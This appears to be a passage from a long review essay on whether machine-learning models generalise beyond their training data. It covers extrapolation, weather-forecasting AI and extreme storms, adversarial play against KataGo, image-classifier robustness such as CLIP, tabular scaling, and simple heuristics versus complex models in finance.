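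The network's construction guarantees that its output eventually follows a straight line, but the straight part could in principle begin very far from the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that the output of very wide two-layer networks approaches a line quickly. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the output was nearly straight almost as soon as it left the training range, and a straight line fitted to the predictions there had an R² above 0.99. If a network learns y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1, then continues at the curve's slope at x = 1, which is 2, it will answer 5 instead of 9 at x = 3. The networks in the experiments failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

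The networks did extrapolate when the true function was linear, if the training data varied in every direction. If one input had been constant throughout training, errors outside the training range were much larger. Marcus's networks from 1997 had this problem because the last binary digit of every number in their training set was 0.

Xu and colleagues also got networks to extrapolate by building the right kind of curve into them. A two-layer network of units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic function correctly, but a four-layer network of the same units failed because stacking them produces higher powers. To use this method, someone has to know the function's shape in advance or search through many designs for it.

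Transformers have a similar weakness with a different cause. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small transformers to classify whether every number in a list is positive, using numbers that were almost always between -3 and 3. When a list contained the number 70, the network based its answer almost entirely on that value and classified the list as all positive even if it also contained negative numbers. It could still classify each number correctly on its own.

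They traced the error to softmax, the formula that decides how much weight the network gives to each item in its input. If item j has the score z_j, its weight is

w_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

If one item's score is 10 higher than all the others, each of the other items gets less than 0.005% of the weight. Scores this large hardly ever occurred in training, so the network had not learned to handle them. Naim and colleagues replaced the exponential used to compute the weights with a function that grows more slowly, and performance on unfamiliar numbers improved substantially. This failure therefore comes from one component that the network's designers can change.

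### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a practical problem that can require a large network to go beyond its training range. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then repeat the step to forecast further ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested one of these models, FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

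Sun and colleagues trained one version of the network on all the global weather data from 1979 to 2015. For other versions, they removed Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, either worldwide or only in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested all versions on Category 5 storms (sustained winds of at least 252 km/h) from 2018 to 2023.

The versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones from any region could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. This failure did not show up in its overall score because cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points on a global map. Sun and colleagues also found some promise in networks trained without one region's strong storms but with those of another. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this kind of transfer between regions, using the unprecedented 2024 rainfall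 in Dubai as its case.

Zhang and colleagues later tested AI models on naturally occurring record-breaking weather. Their 2026 paper, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, reported that the AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, especially for heat. Physics-based models, which calculate the weather from equations for the motion and heating of air, did better.

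Two studies from October 2026 question how much of this difference comes from the networks. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that most of the AI models in earlier tests give a single forecast and are trained to reduce its squared error. By that measure, the best forecast is the average of all likely outcomes. If 36°C and 42°C are equally likely, the best forecast is 39°C, which fails to predict that a 40°C record will be broken, even though the chance of that is one in two. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, which may well be 42°C.

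*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three single-forecast networks with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The physics-based model usually did best on scores that counted only occasions when a record occurred. These scores ignore false alarms, so they reward a forecaster who always predicts records. The networks generally did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. Most of the difference came from how often each model predicted extremes, and little from how well its forecasts distinguished when an extreme was likely.

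Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of many forecasts that represent the range of likely outcomes. They used two AI models and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble to forecast heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records lay above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble then predicted records too often, and WeatherNext 2 still did better on scores that account for this.

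These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. A record in this test was a temperature above the highest value for that place, month and time of day between 1979 and 2017. A record for London may be an ordinary July temperature in Seville, so the training data probably included similar heat elsewhere. In Sun and colleagues' main test, by contrast, the training data included no strong cyclones from any part of the world.

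The evidence on cyclones is mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 (which they call FGN) predicted the position of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble, but tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The reconstruction of past weather it mainly learned from also underestimates them, so at least some of this error may come from the data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. Its forecasts of track, strength and size for storms from 2023 to 2025 had an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models. The training data for both networks included strong storms, which FourCastNet's lacked.

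*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) gives more direct evidence that networks can sometimes go beyond their training range. Its model, StormGen, generated many rainstorms longer and more intense than those left in its training data, approaching the most extreme storms that the researchers had withheld. Its task was easier than forecasting in one respect, because it had to produce plausible storms, whereas a forecaster must recognise that a particular storm is about to become extreme.

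### Unusual play in Go

Sun and colleagues deliberately created a gap in the training data, but such gaps also arise naturally in Go. The strongest programs, including the freely available KataGo, learn mainly by playing against themselves, so their training data consists of positions that their own style of play tends to produce.

Researchers trained an opponent solely to find positions that KataGo handles badly. It won most of its games against versions of KataGo that were far stronger than any human, although it played poorly by ordinary standards. In its best-known attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the opponent's, and the opponent surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the ring. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help during the games.

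Attempts to fix this have had limited success. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and researchers tried repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different type of network. The new versions defended much better against the attacks they had trained on, but newly trained opponents beat them in other ways.

As in Marcus's experiment, the rules never changed, but an opponent looking for weaknesses will steer the game towards positions unlike those the programs trained on. The same programs remain far better than people against opponents who play normally.

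### Limits that bind every learner

Some failures are clearly specific to networks. Go players of modest strength can see that a ring of stones is in danger, and a child who has learned to copy even numbers can copy odd ones. The cyclone test is harder to classify. A physics-based model can simulate a stronger storm than any on record because its equations hold for weak and strong storms alike. But people supplied those equations, while FourCastNet had to learn from data how the atmosphere behaves.

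Prior knowledge also explains why a person wouldn't use the background to tell the cows from the camels in the example. People know that animals keep their shape when they walk onto different ground. A learner that has only the two cues and the training pictures has no reason to prefer shape to background.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes two possible new settings that are consistent with the same training data but require different answers to some inputs. If q is the share of such inputs and there are only two possible answers, any answer a learner gives to one of these inputs will be wrong in one of the two settings. Its error rates in the two settings therefore add up to at least q, so in one of them it is wrong at least q/2 of the time. If q is 100%, no learner can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin. More training data from the old setting can't help, because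 the data would be the same in either case. A larger network, a simple rule or human intuition can't help either.

A learner can avoid these failures only if it has information about the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues analysed learners that minimise a weighted error, αε_T + (1 − α)ε_S, where ε_T is the error on a few labelled cases from the new setting and ε_S is the error on many from the old. The penalty for the difference between the settings is proportional to 1 − α, so it shrinks as the new cases get more weight, but relying on a small sample adds errors of its own. The recency heuristic for flu is close to the extreme case of α = 1, since it uses only the latest figure. A learner can also be allowed to refuse to answer when unlabelled cases from the new setting look too different from its training data. This would help a network that meets a strange picture, but not the parent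 at the river, where nothing visible has changed.

There are also systems on which every algorithm fails, even though their rules never change. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) considered systems that follow a fixed but unknown rule, x_{n+1} = F(x_n), where x_n is the state at step n. The learner can use any number of pairs of successive states, and must find the Koopman spectrum, which describes the frequencies and the growth or decay rates in the system's behaviour.

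Colbrook and colleagues proved that, for certain broad classes of systems, no algorithm converges to the right answer for every system in the class as its data increase. An algorithm that makes random choices can't guarantee success with a probability above 50%. For each algorithm, they constructed a system on which it fails, by altering the system's behaviour in a way that still fits the data the algorithm has used so far. This is possible because long-term averages can settle arbitrarily slowly, so the algorithm can't tell when it has seen enough data. The algorithm may also be unable to distinguish a system's temporary behaviour from its long-term behaviour.

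According to a University of Cambridge news article, the result shows that even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve some problems, however much data it has. This is correct, but the theorem is about guarantees for a whole class of systems. A particular system in the class may be easy to learn, and an algorithm that can't find the spectrum may still predict the next step well. The result also applies to every possible algorithm, not just AI.

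Colbrook and colleagues also showed that such systems can be learned if they preserve volume, as idealised frictionless systems do, and the learner knows in advance how smooth F is. Under these conditions, an algorithm exists that always converges and gives limits on its own error. The researchers used methods of this kind to forecast Arctic sea ice from 2012 to 2020. When forecasting more than one month ahead, their model classified areas as ice or open water more accurately than IceNet, a leading deep-learning model. IceNet has 44 million weights and took more than a day to train on a graphics processor, while their model trained on a laptop in less than a second.

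## Do bigger models and more data reduce the failure?

IceNet had far more weights than the model that beat it on Arctic sea ice, but the two also used different methods, so the result is weak evidence about size. A better test compares many models that differ in size or training data, on both familiar and shifted cases. Image recognition has the most such comparisons. Most start from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, and use test sets that differ from it in known ways.

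### Measuring robustness

Models that do better on familiar pictures usually do better on shifted ones too, so a new model may score well under shift simply because it is a better classifier overall. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for this, called effective robustness.

Researchers first test many ordinary models on both kinds of picture. They plot each model as a point, with its in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy under shift on the vertical axis, and fit a line through the points. The effective robustness of a new model f is its vertical distance above that line:

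ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − b(acc_in(f)),

where acc_in and acc_shift are the model's accuracies on the two test sets and b is the fitted line.

Suppose the line predicts 60% accuracy under shift for a model with 75% in-distribution accuracy. If the model scores 70% under shift, its effective robustness is 10 points. Another model also scores 70% under shift, but its in-distribution accuracy is 85%, for which the line predicts 70%, so its effective robustness is zero. The two models handle the shifted pictures equally well, but the second needs much higher in-distribution accuracy to do so. Even the first model loses five points under shift, so a positive score doesn't mean that the shift does no harm.

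### Accuracy on the line

The line relating models' accuracy on an old test to their accuracy on a new one first appeared in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected new test pictures by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on the new pictures, while people do about equally well on both sets. A model's accuracy on the old pictures predicts its accuracy on the new ones almost exactly.

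In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested them under many kinds of shift, including fog, unfamiliar wildlife cameras and the passage of time. For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, a line fitted the results with an R² of 0.984. For the new ImageNet pictures, R² was 0.996.

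Larger networks, longer training and more pictures from the same source moved models along the line but not off it. In one test, the researchers used between 1% and 80% of a standard set of small pictures, and the line stayed the same. Older, much simpler methods, such as nearest neighbours and random forests, fell on the same line, so they lost as much accuracy under these shifts as deep networks with the same in-distribution accuracy. This is some evidence that the loss isn't specific to deep learning.

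Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model in which such a line appears. Suppose there are two classes, with cases scattered evenly around a centre at μ for one class and −μ for the other, with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the features by a vector of weights θ, of length 1, and answers according to the sign of the result. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A shift then moves the centres to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and changes the spread to γσ. The accuracy becomes

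Φ((αθ·μ + βθ·Δ)/(γσ)).

In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen beforehand, so the term with Δ nearly vanishes. This leaves

Φ⁻¹(acc_shift) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_in),

which is a straight line if both axes use the scale Φ⁻¹, as the researchers' plots do. With α/γ = 0.7, an in-distribution accuracy of 75% corresponds to 68% under shift, 95% to 88%, and 99% to 95%. Improving on familiar cases therefore still pays off.

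The argument assumes that θ is unrelated to Δ. An adversary who has studied the model can choose a direction that worsens its performance, much as the trained opponents did with KataGo. Conversely, a model can perform above the line if some of its training data contain information about the shift.

Under some real shifts, models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies don't fall on a line. In Camelyon17, the set of tissue images mentioned earlier, models must detect tumours in images from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this spread. In such cases, high in-distribution accuracy is almost no guide to accuracy elsewhere.

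### Why CLIP did better

In 2021, OpenAI published CLIP, which scored well above the ImageNet line. OpenAI had trained it to match 400 million pictures from the web to their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP lost about 6 points on the new ImageNet pictures, half the usual loss. Years of work on new training methods had brought no such improvement.

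CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately. They found the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on these pictures with the captions and another with the usual labels. The network trained with captions was no more robust than the other. They then took 15 million pictures from the photo site Flickr, turned the captions into category labels by searching for matching words, and trained a classifier without any language model. It did about as well as a CLIP-style model trained on the same data.

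The number of pictures wasn't the cause either, since training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the greater variety of the training pictures. Captions helped indirectly, because captioned pictures don't need consistent labels, which makes it practical to train on a much wider range of them.

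The earlier example of cows and camels helps explain why variety matters so much more than quantity. In that example, shape indicated the right animal 90% of the time, while the background matched the animal in 95% of the old collection but only 20% of the new one. If a share s of the training pictures comes from the new collection, the background matches in 0.95 − 0.75s of all training pictures. Shape therefore becomes the better single cue once s exceeds one fifteenth, or about 7%. Ten times as many pictures from the old collection would leave the match at 95%, and the background would still be the better cue.

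### Extrapolation or wider experience

CLIP's results could mean that it had learned to cope with unfamiliar pictures, or that few of the test pictures were unfamiliar to it. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the usual tests use sketches and paintings, which are rare in ImageNet but common on the web. In two experiments, overlapping teams of researchers tried to find out which explanation was right by removing such pictures from the training data and training CLIP again from scratch.

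*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) used LAION, a public collection of web pictures with captions. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard test of sketches, while ImageNet contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP was right on 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those without a close match. For each test sketch, the researchers then discarded every training picture that resembled it more than the closest ImageNet picture did. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures.

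Accuracy on the sketches fell surprisingly little, from 50.2% to 44.8%. The ImageNet line predicts only about 14% for a model with the same ordinary accuracy, so close copies of the test pictures explain little of CLIP's advantage. But the researchers noted that many sketches of other things remained in the training set. A model might recognise a sketch of a dog because it had seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

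In the follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole styles of picture from the training data. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and the like) or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Using these classifiers, they found that at least 11 million renditions had remained after the 2023 removal. They then trained CLIP on 57 million photographs and compared it with versions trained on the same number of pictures, including renditions. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed pictures of the wrong kind.

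| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them, though the remaining 17.8% was still far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. Models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so part of what they learned from photographs carried over. On difficult photographs, such as objects seen from unusual angles, the photographs-only model kept all of CLIP's effective robustness.

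The photographs-only set probably still contained some other pictures, perhaps around a million of its 57 million, because the researchers set the filter so that about 98% of the pictures it accepted would be photographs. A perfect filter might have lowered the 17.8% further.

More photographs did not close the gap. On most rendition tests, the photographs-only model was roughly 40% as accurate as a model trained on a random web sample, across training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, and they write in their 2024 paper that web-scale data creates only "the illusion" of generalisation to new domains. Their prediction extrapolates from one fairly small type of network and at most a seventh as many pictures as the original CLIP was trained on. The word "illusion" also understates the practical gain, because a system trained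 on drawings does recognise drawings, and for most uses it doesn't matter whether this counts as generalisation to a new domain.

How CLIP reduced the failure matters for Gigerenzer's argument. Its training data covered more kinds of images, so fewer new images differed from what it was trained on. This approach works when examples of the new cases already exist and someone can collect them, but nobody can collect examples of events that haven't happened yet.

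### Text and records from later years

Language models face this problem because language and events keep changing after training ends. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues tested language models on text from after their training period and found that the later the text was, the worse the models predicted it. Larger models did not solve the problem, but updating a model with recent text reduced it. One would expect this when the problem comes from changes in the world rather than a lack of variety in the training data. A larger model can learn more from text written before an election, but that text doesn't contain the result. Chatbots now often search the web before they answer, which gives them recent facts without changing their weights.

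Newer evidence on change over time comes from tables of records. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) assembled eight practical prediction tasks, including weather, flight delays, bank fraud, cooking times for food orders and movements in financial markets. For each task, they trained models on datasets ranging from 10,000 rows to as many as about ten million. In seven of the tasks, the test rows came from a later period than the training rows. They also set aside some rows from the training period as an in-distribution test.

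More data usually helped, even on the later rows, but the gains could be small. On cooking times, going from 10,000 rows to nine million lowered the root mean squared error by 2.7% for one simple neural network and by 2.5% for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. On the market data, most methods stopped improving at around one million rows. This fits Gigerenzer's view that large amounts of data are less useful in unstable settings, but the gains were limited for trees as much as for networks.

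The results got worse when the researchers changed how they selected models. Developers normally train many versions with different settings, save each at several stages, and keep the saved version that does best on a validation set of cases held back from training. These cases can come from the training period or a later one. In the flight delay data, the training rows ran from 2016 to 2022, the later validation rows came from 2023, and the test rows came from 2024.

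The choice of validation set made little difference at smaller training sizes but could matter a great deal from around a million rows. With later validation rows, performance on the test period generally improved or levelled off as the training data grew. With validation rows from the training period, more data still improved in-distribution results but worsened results on the later rows in several tasks. The effect was clearest for simple neural networks on weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, mostly showed smaller gains or a mild decline. Worse results here mean higher prediction error for most tasks and lower average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks true cases ahead of false ones) for the others, rather than lower accuracy in the strict sense.

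The cows and camels example shows one way more data can do harm. Suppose a learner sees 20 pictures from the old collection and keeps whichever cue, background or shape, leads to fewer mistakes on them, tossing a coin if they tie. Background is the better cue in that collection, but with so few pictures the learner will pick shape by luck about 28% of the time.

| Pictures seen | Chance of choosing shape | Expected accuracy, old collection | Expected accuracy, new collection |
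|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 93.6% | about 40% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 95% | 20% |

With a larger sample, the learner more reliably identifies the best cue for the old collection, but that cue fails in the new one. The failure would show up on a validation set from the new collection but not on one from the old collection. Real tasks involve many cues of varying reliability, so Rubachev and colleagues may have observed a more complicated version of this, or something else.

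They also varied the size of the models, training 95,700 small networks with about 10,000 to 10 million parameters. On data from the training period, larger networks did better on almost every task, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On later data, larger networks brought little or no consistent gain, and about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best results on most tasks. Someone who ran only the usual test, on data from the training period, would therefore choose a much larger network than they needed for later data.

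Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of system, learn from huge numbers of artificial tables. They then read the training rows for a task as part of their input, without adjusting their weights. The latest of these models benefited more consistently from extra rows than earlier ones. To test a stronger shift, the researchers restricted the training rows to an unrepresentative period. For weather, they kept only rows from late spring and tested on July. For flight delays, they kept only rows from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested on 2024. They then gave TabPFN v3.5, one of the leading models, some additional rows from closer to the test period. These helped, but predictions still got worse as the number of rows from the old period grew. A simple network that used the newer rows only to choose between versions was generally more stable.

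A model can't learn what July is like from more rows of late-spring data. Recent data, used in the right way, fixed the failure. The recency heuristic also relies on recent data to handle a jump in flu cases.

### Larger models without more data

The clearest test of size alone is to enlarge a network without changing its training data, since extra data can carry information about the shift. Li and colleagues did this in their work on generative classifiers and found that extra size helped ordinary classifiers little under shift. Going from 50 layers to 101 and then 152 did not improve performance on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On satellite images, performance improved from 50 to 101 layers but not from 101 to 152.

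Larger generative classifiers did considerably better than smaller ones on two of three datasets, satellite images and online comments, both in-distribution and under shift. On Camelyon17, however, a smaller model did better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfit the limited training data. That is plausible, but Miller and colleagues found large differences on Camelyon17 between models with the same in-distribution accuracy, so a comparison of two sizes there is weaker evidence than the results on the other two datasets.

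Changing the method mattered more than changing the size. On a test of recognizing whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, the generative classifier was 91.2% accurate in-distribution, compared with 92.4% for the ordinary one. On each classifier's worst group, the generative classifier scored 69.4% and the ordinary one 50.5%. This result did not depend on the extra pictures that had helped CLIP. On the satellite images and Waterbirds, however, generative classifiers stayed on the same line as ordinary ones, but further along it.

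This robustness requires more inference compute. To choose between two classes, the image version adds random noise to the picture 100 times and checks how well the network removes it under each class. This takes 200 runs, while an ordinary classifier needs one. Li and colleagues say the method currently needs too much compute to be practical.

### Transfer in biology

Biologists often need a model to work in places where nobody has labelled any data. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion piece in *PLOS Biology*, that standard test scores give false confidence in such cases. The paper contains no new experiments. Its most striking example is a network from a 2020 study by Tabak and colleagues, which learned to identify animals from over 3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 studies across the United States. The network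 was about 97% accurate on pictures from its training domain, but its accuracy fell as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray say this happens because pictures vary in distance, angle, background and the other species present, and no test set can contain every combination. They conclude that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. They want authors to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also recommend online tools that let users try a model on their own labelled pictures before relying on it.

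The example supports testing locally, but the general conclusion goes too far. Miller and colleagues also tested models on wildlife cameras absent from the training data. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the new cameras fairly well among networks first trained on ImageNet, with an R² of 0.88, but less well among those that weren't, with an R² of 0.54. A benchmark can therefore help rank models even when it greatly overstates how well they will do. Measuring the drop in accuracy still requires labelled pictures from the new place.

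Models that don't use deep learning can also transfer poorly in biology. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* (2026) tested how well models predict the effect of drugs on cancer cells. One of them was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is not a neural network. After the researchers removed average differences between drugs, which make prediction look easier than it is, the random forest's predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the true responses for new cell lines, and 0.29 for cells from a type of tissue missing from the training data.

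Newer networks don't always transfer better than old ones either. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) compared methods for predicting how cells respond to a stimulus in a group absent from the training data. The strongest recent network beat one from 2019 on all nine measures in two datasets. In two datasets of gut cells, it beat the older network on three measures in one and none in the other. The paper promotes a rival method that doesn't use a neural network, and all the networks were run with their default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the difference.

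### When scale helps, does nothing or does harm

Whether scale helps depends first on what the additional data contain. If they include cases like those in the new setting, even a modest share of such cases can change which cues a model relies on. More data of the old kind can still help when the same cues work in both settings. The model then makes fewer mistakes in each, though the drop in accuracy between them may hardly change.

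Once a smaller model has learned the cues that the old and new settings share, a larger model does no better in the new setting, because the remaining cues are useful only in the old one. The larger model does worse if those remaining cues are misleading in the new setting and developers compare versions only on old cases, since they will tend to prefer the version that relies on those cues most. If the training set is small, a larger model may also overfit.

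These conditions count against the strong instability claim, at least for changes that already have some examples. CLIP's designers didn't have to foresee a particular test of sketches, because the web already contained millions of drawings. For changes over time, developers can check whether they are in the helpful or the harmful case only after the change has begun. Flights from 2023 could guide the choice of a model for 2024, but in early 2009 developers had no data from a flu season that peaked outside winter on which to test Google Flu Trends.

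## Do simple rules beat complex models at predicting people, markets and events?

When examples of the new conditions don't exist yet, a forecaster can still choose how much to estimate from the old ones. Gigerenzer and the cognitive scientist Henry Brighton argued in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that simple rules often predict well because they estimate very little. They were right that estimating less can help, but the reason has less to do with change than Gigerenzer's examples suggest, since it applies equally in a world that never changes if data are scarce and noisy.

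### Bias, variance and noise

The trade-off between bias and variance, which came up in the dispute over Google Flu Trends, can be stated exactly. Suppose that an outcome y equals f(x) plus random noise with variance σ², and that a method fits its forecast f̂(x) to a sample of past cases. Averaged over all possible samples, the expected squared error on a new case is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (f(x) − E[f̂(x)])² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ².

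The first term is the square of the bias, the second is the variance, and the third is noise that no method can remove. More data reduces the variance, but not the bias of a rule that is too simple.

Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000, then used the curves to predict the whole year. Curves with more terms fitted the 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve, a degree-four polynomial, made the best predictions.

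The success of a rule that estimates nothing depends entirely on its bias. An investor might want to estimate a share's expected yearly return when actual returns vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of n past years is an unbiased estimate with a variance of 400/n. A rule that uses 6% for every share has no variance. If the true figure is 8%, the rule's squared bias is 4, and the average becomes the better estimate only after 100 years. If the true figure is 16%, the squared bias is 100, and the average is better after four years. Ignoring data therefore gives better estimates when the data are noisy and the rule's guess is roughly right.

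### Dividing money equally

Gigerenzer's favourite financial example is the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N investments. The sophisticated alternative is mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. The investor chooses a vector of portfolio weights w to maximise

w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw,

where μ holds the expected returns above the riskless rate, Σ holds their variances and covariances, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The solution is w = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ. No portfolio could do better by this standard if μ and Σ were known exactly. In practice the investor must estimate them, and 50 investments require 50 expected returns and 1,275 variances and covariances. The formula then puts too much money into investments whose past returns happened to be high.

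In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 1/N, which divides money equally among the assets, with 14 optimising models on seven sets of investments. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the riskless rate divided by its standard deviation. For a portfolio of American industry sectors, the monthly ratio was 0.19 for 1/N and 0.08 for basic mean-variance optimisation. The best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight, would have reached 0.38, so estimation error lowered the ratio by much more than perfect optimisation would have raised it. None of the 14 models consistently beat 1/N across the seven sets.

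DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that the basic method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to overtake 1/N with 25 investments, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The calculation assumes that the probabilities of different returns stay the same, so even in a stable market, estimation error would make the optimiser do worse than 1/N until it had that much data. Instability makes this worse indirectly, because no market stays the same long enough for anyone to collect 250 years of comparable data.

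The result also depends on what the optimiser has to estimate. In *In Defense of Optimization* (2010), Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington objected that tests of this kind take expected returns from records of only five or ten years. When they used longer records, or just assumed plausible returns, optimised portfolios did better than 1/N. As in the example of the single share, expected returns are very hard to estimate, so a rough assumption can be better than an estimate, but the risks may still be worth estimating.

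### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge was a contest that tested how well complex models could predict people's lives. Matthew Salganik and more than 100 colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. By the time the children were nine, researchers had collected nearly 13,000 variables on each family.

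The organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the family struggled to pay for necessities. Teams received the outcomes for half of the families as training data, and the organisers held back others for the final test. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of which used machine learning.

The organisers measured accuracy by R², on which predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a baseline regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

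The simple model came close to models with thousands of variables but did not beat them, though people often cite the result as a victory for simple rules. Coming that close is a good reason to prefer the simple model when a decision has to be explained or checked. It was also a regression whose weights were fitted to data, so the result doesn't show how well a rule that estimates nothing would do.

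The challenge also did not test the claim about instability, because the families in the final test belonged to the same cohort as those in the training data, and the outcomes for both groups came from the same wave of interviews. Different teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. This suggests that the data limited the accuracy of the predictions, either because the training set of about 2,100 families was too small or because much of what happens to a child between nine and 15 cannot be predicted from survey data.

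### The dispute over very large models in finance

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), by Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou, reports that models with a thousand times more parameters than data points can time the American stock market better than small ones, with as little as 12 months of training data. Such models would be useless if variance always grew with the number of parameters.

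They started from 15 economic predictors, such as interest rates and dividend yields, and turned them into as many as 12,000 new variables by multiplying them by random numbers and taking sines and cosines. These are called random features. Only the final weights on the features are fitted to data, by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With the features in a matrix S and the past returns in R, the weights are

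β̂ = (S′S + zI)⁻¹S′R,

where z sets the size of the penalty. Each month, the resulting forecast determines how much to invest in the market for the following month. The researchers average over many random draws so that the result doesn't depend on one set of random numbers.

Kelly and colleagues' explanation starts from the ratio c = p/n, where p is the number of features and n is the number of months. When c is close to 1, the model has just enough freedom to fit every month exactly, which often takes extreme weights, so the variance is enormous. When c is much larger, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data, and ridge regression favours small ones. Adding features can then lower the variance, and the larger set describes the true relationship more closely. The forecasts are still poor by the usual measure, R², which they found could be well below zero while the strategy made money.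 This is possible if forecasts are much too large but tend to point in the right direction.

Stefan Nagel replied in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) that the apparent gain is an artefact. The same forecast can be written in another form,

r̂ = k′(K + zI)⁻¹R,

where K is a table of how similar the training months are to one another in their features, and k lists how similar each of them is to the current month. However many features there are, the forecast is a weighted sum of 12 past returns. As features are added, and after rescaling, the similarities settle down to a fixed function of the original predictors. Because those predictors change slowly, the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The model therefore buys when the market has recently risen, which is a momentum strategy, and it bets less when the predictors are volatile.

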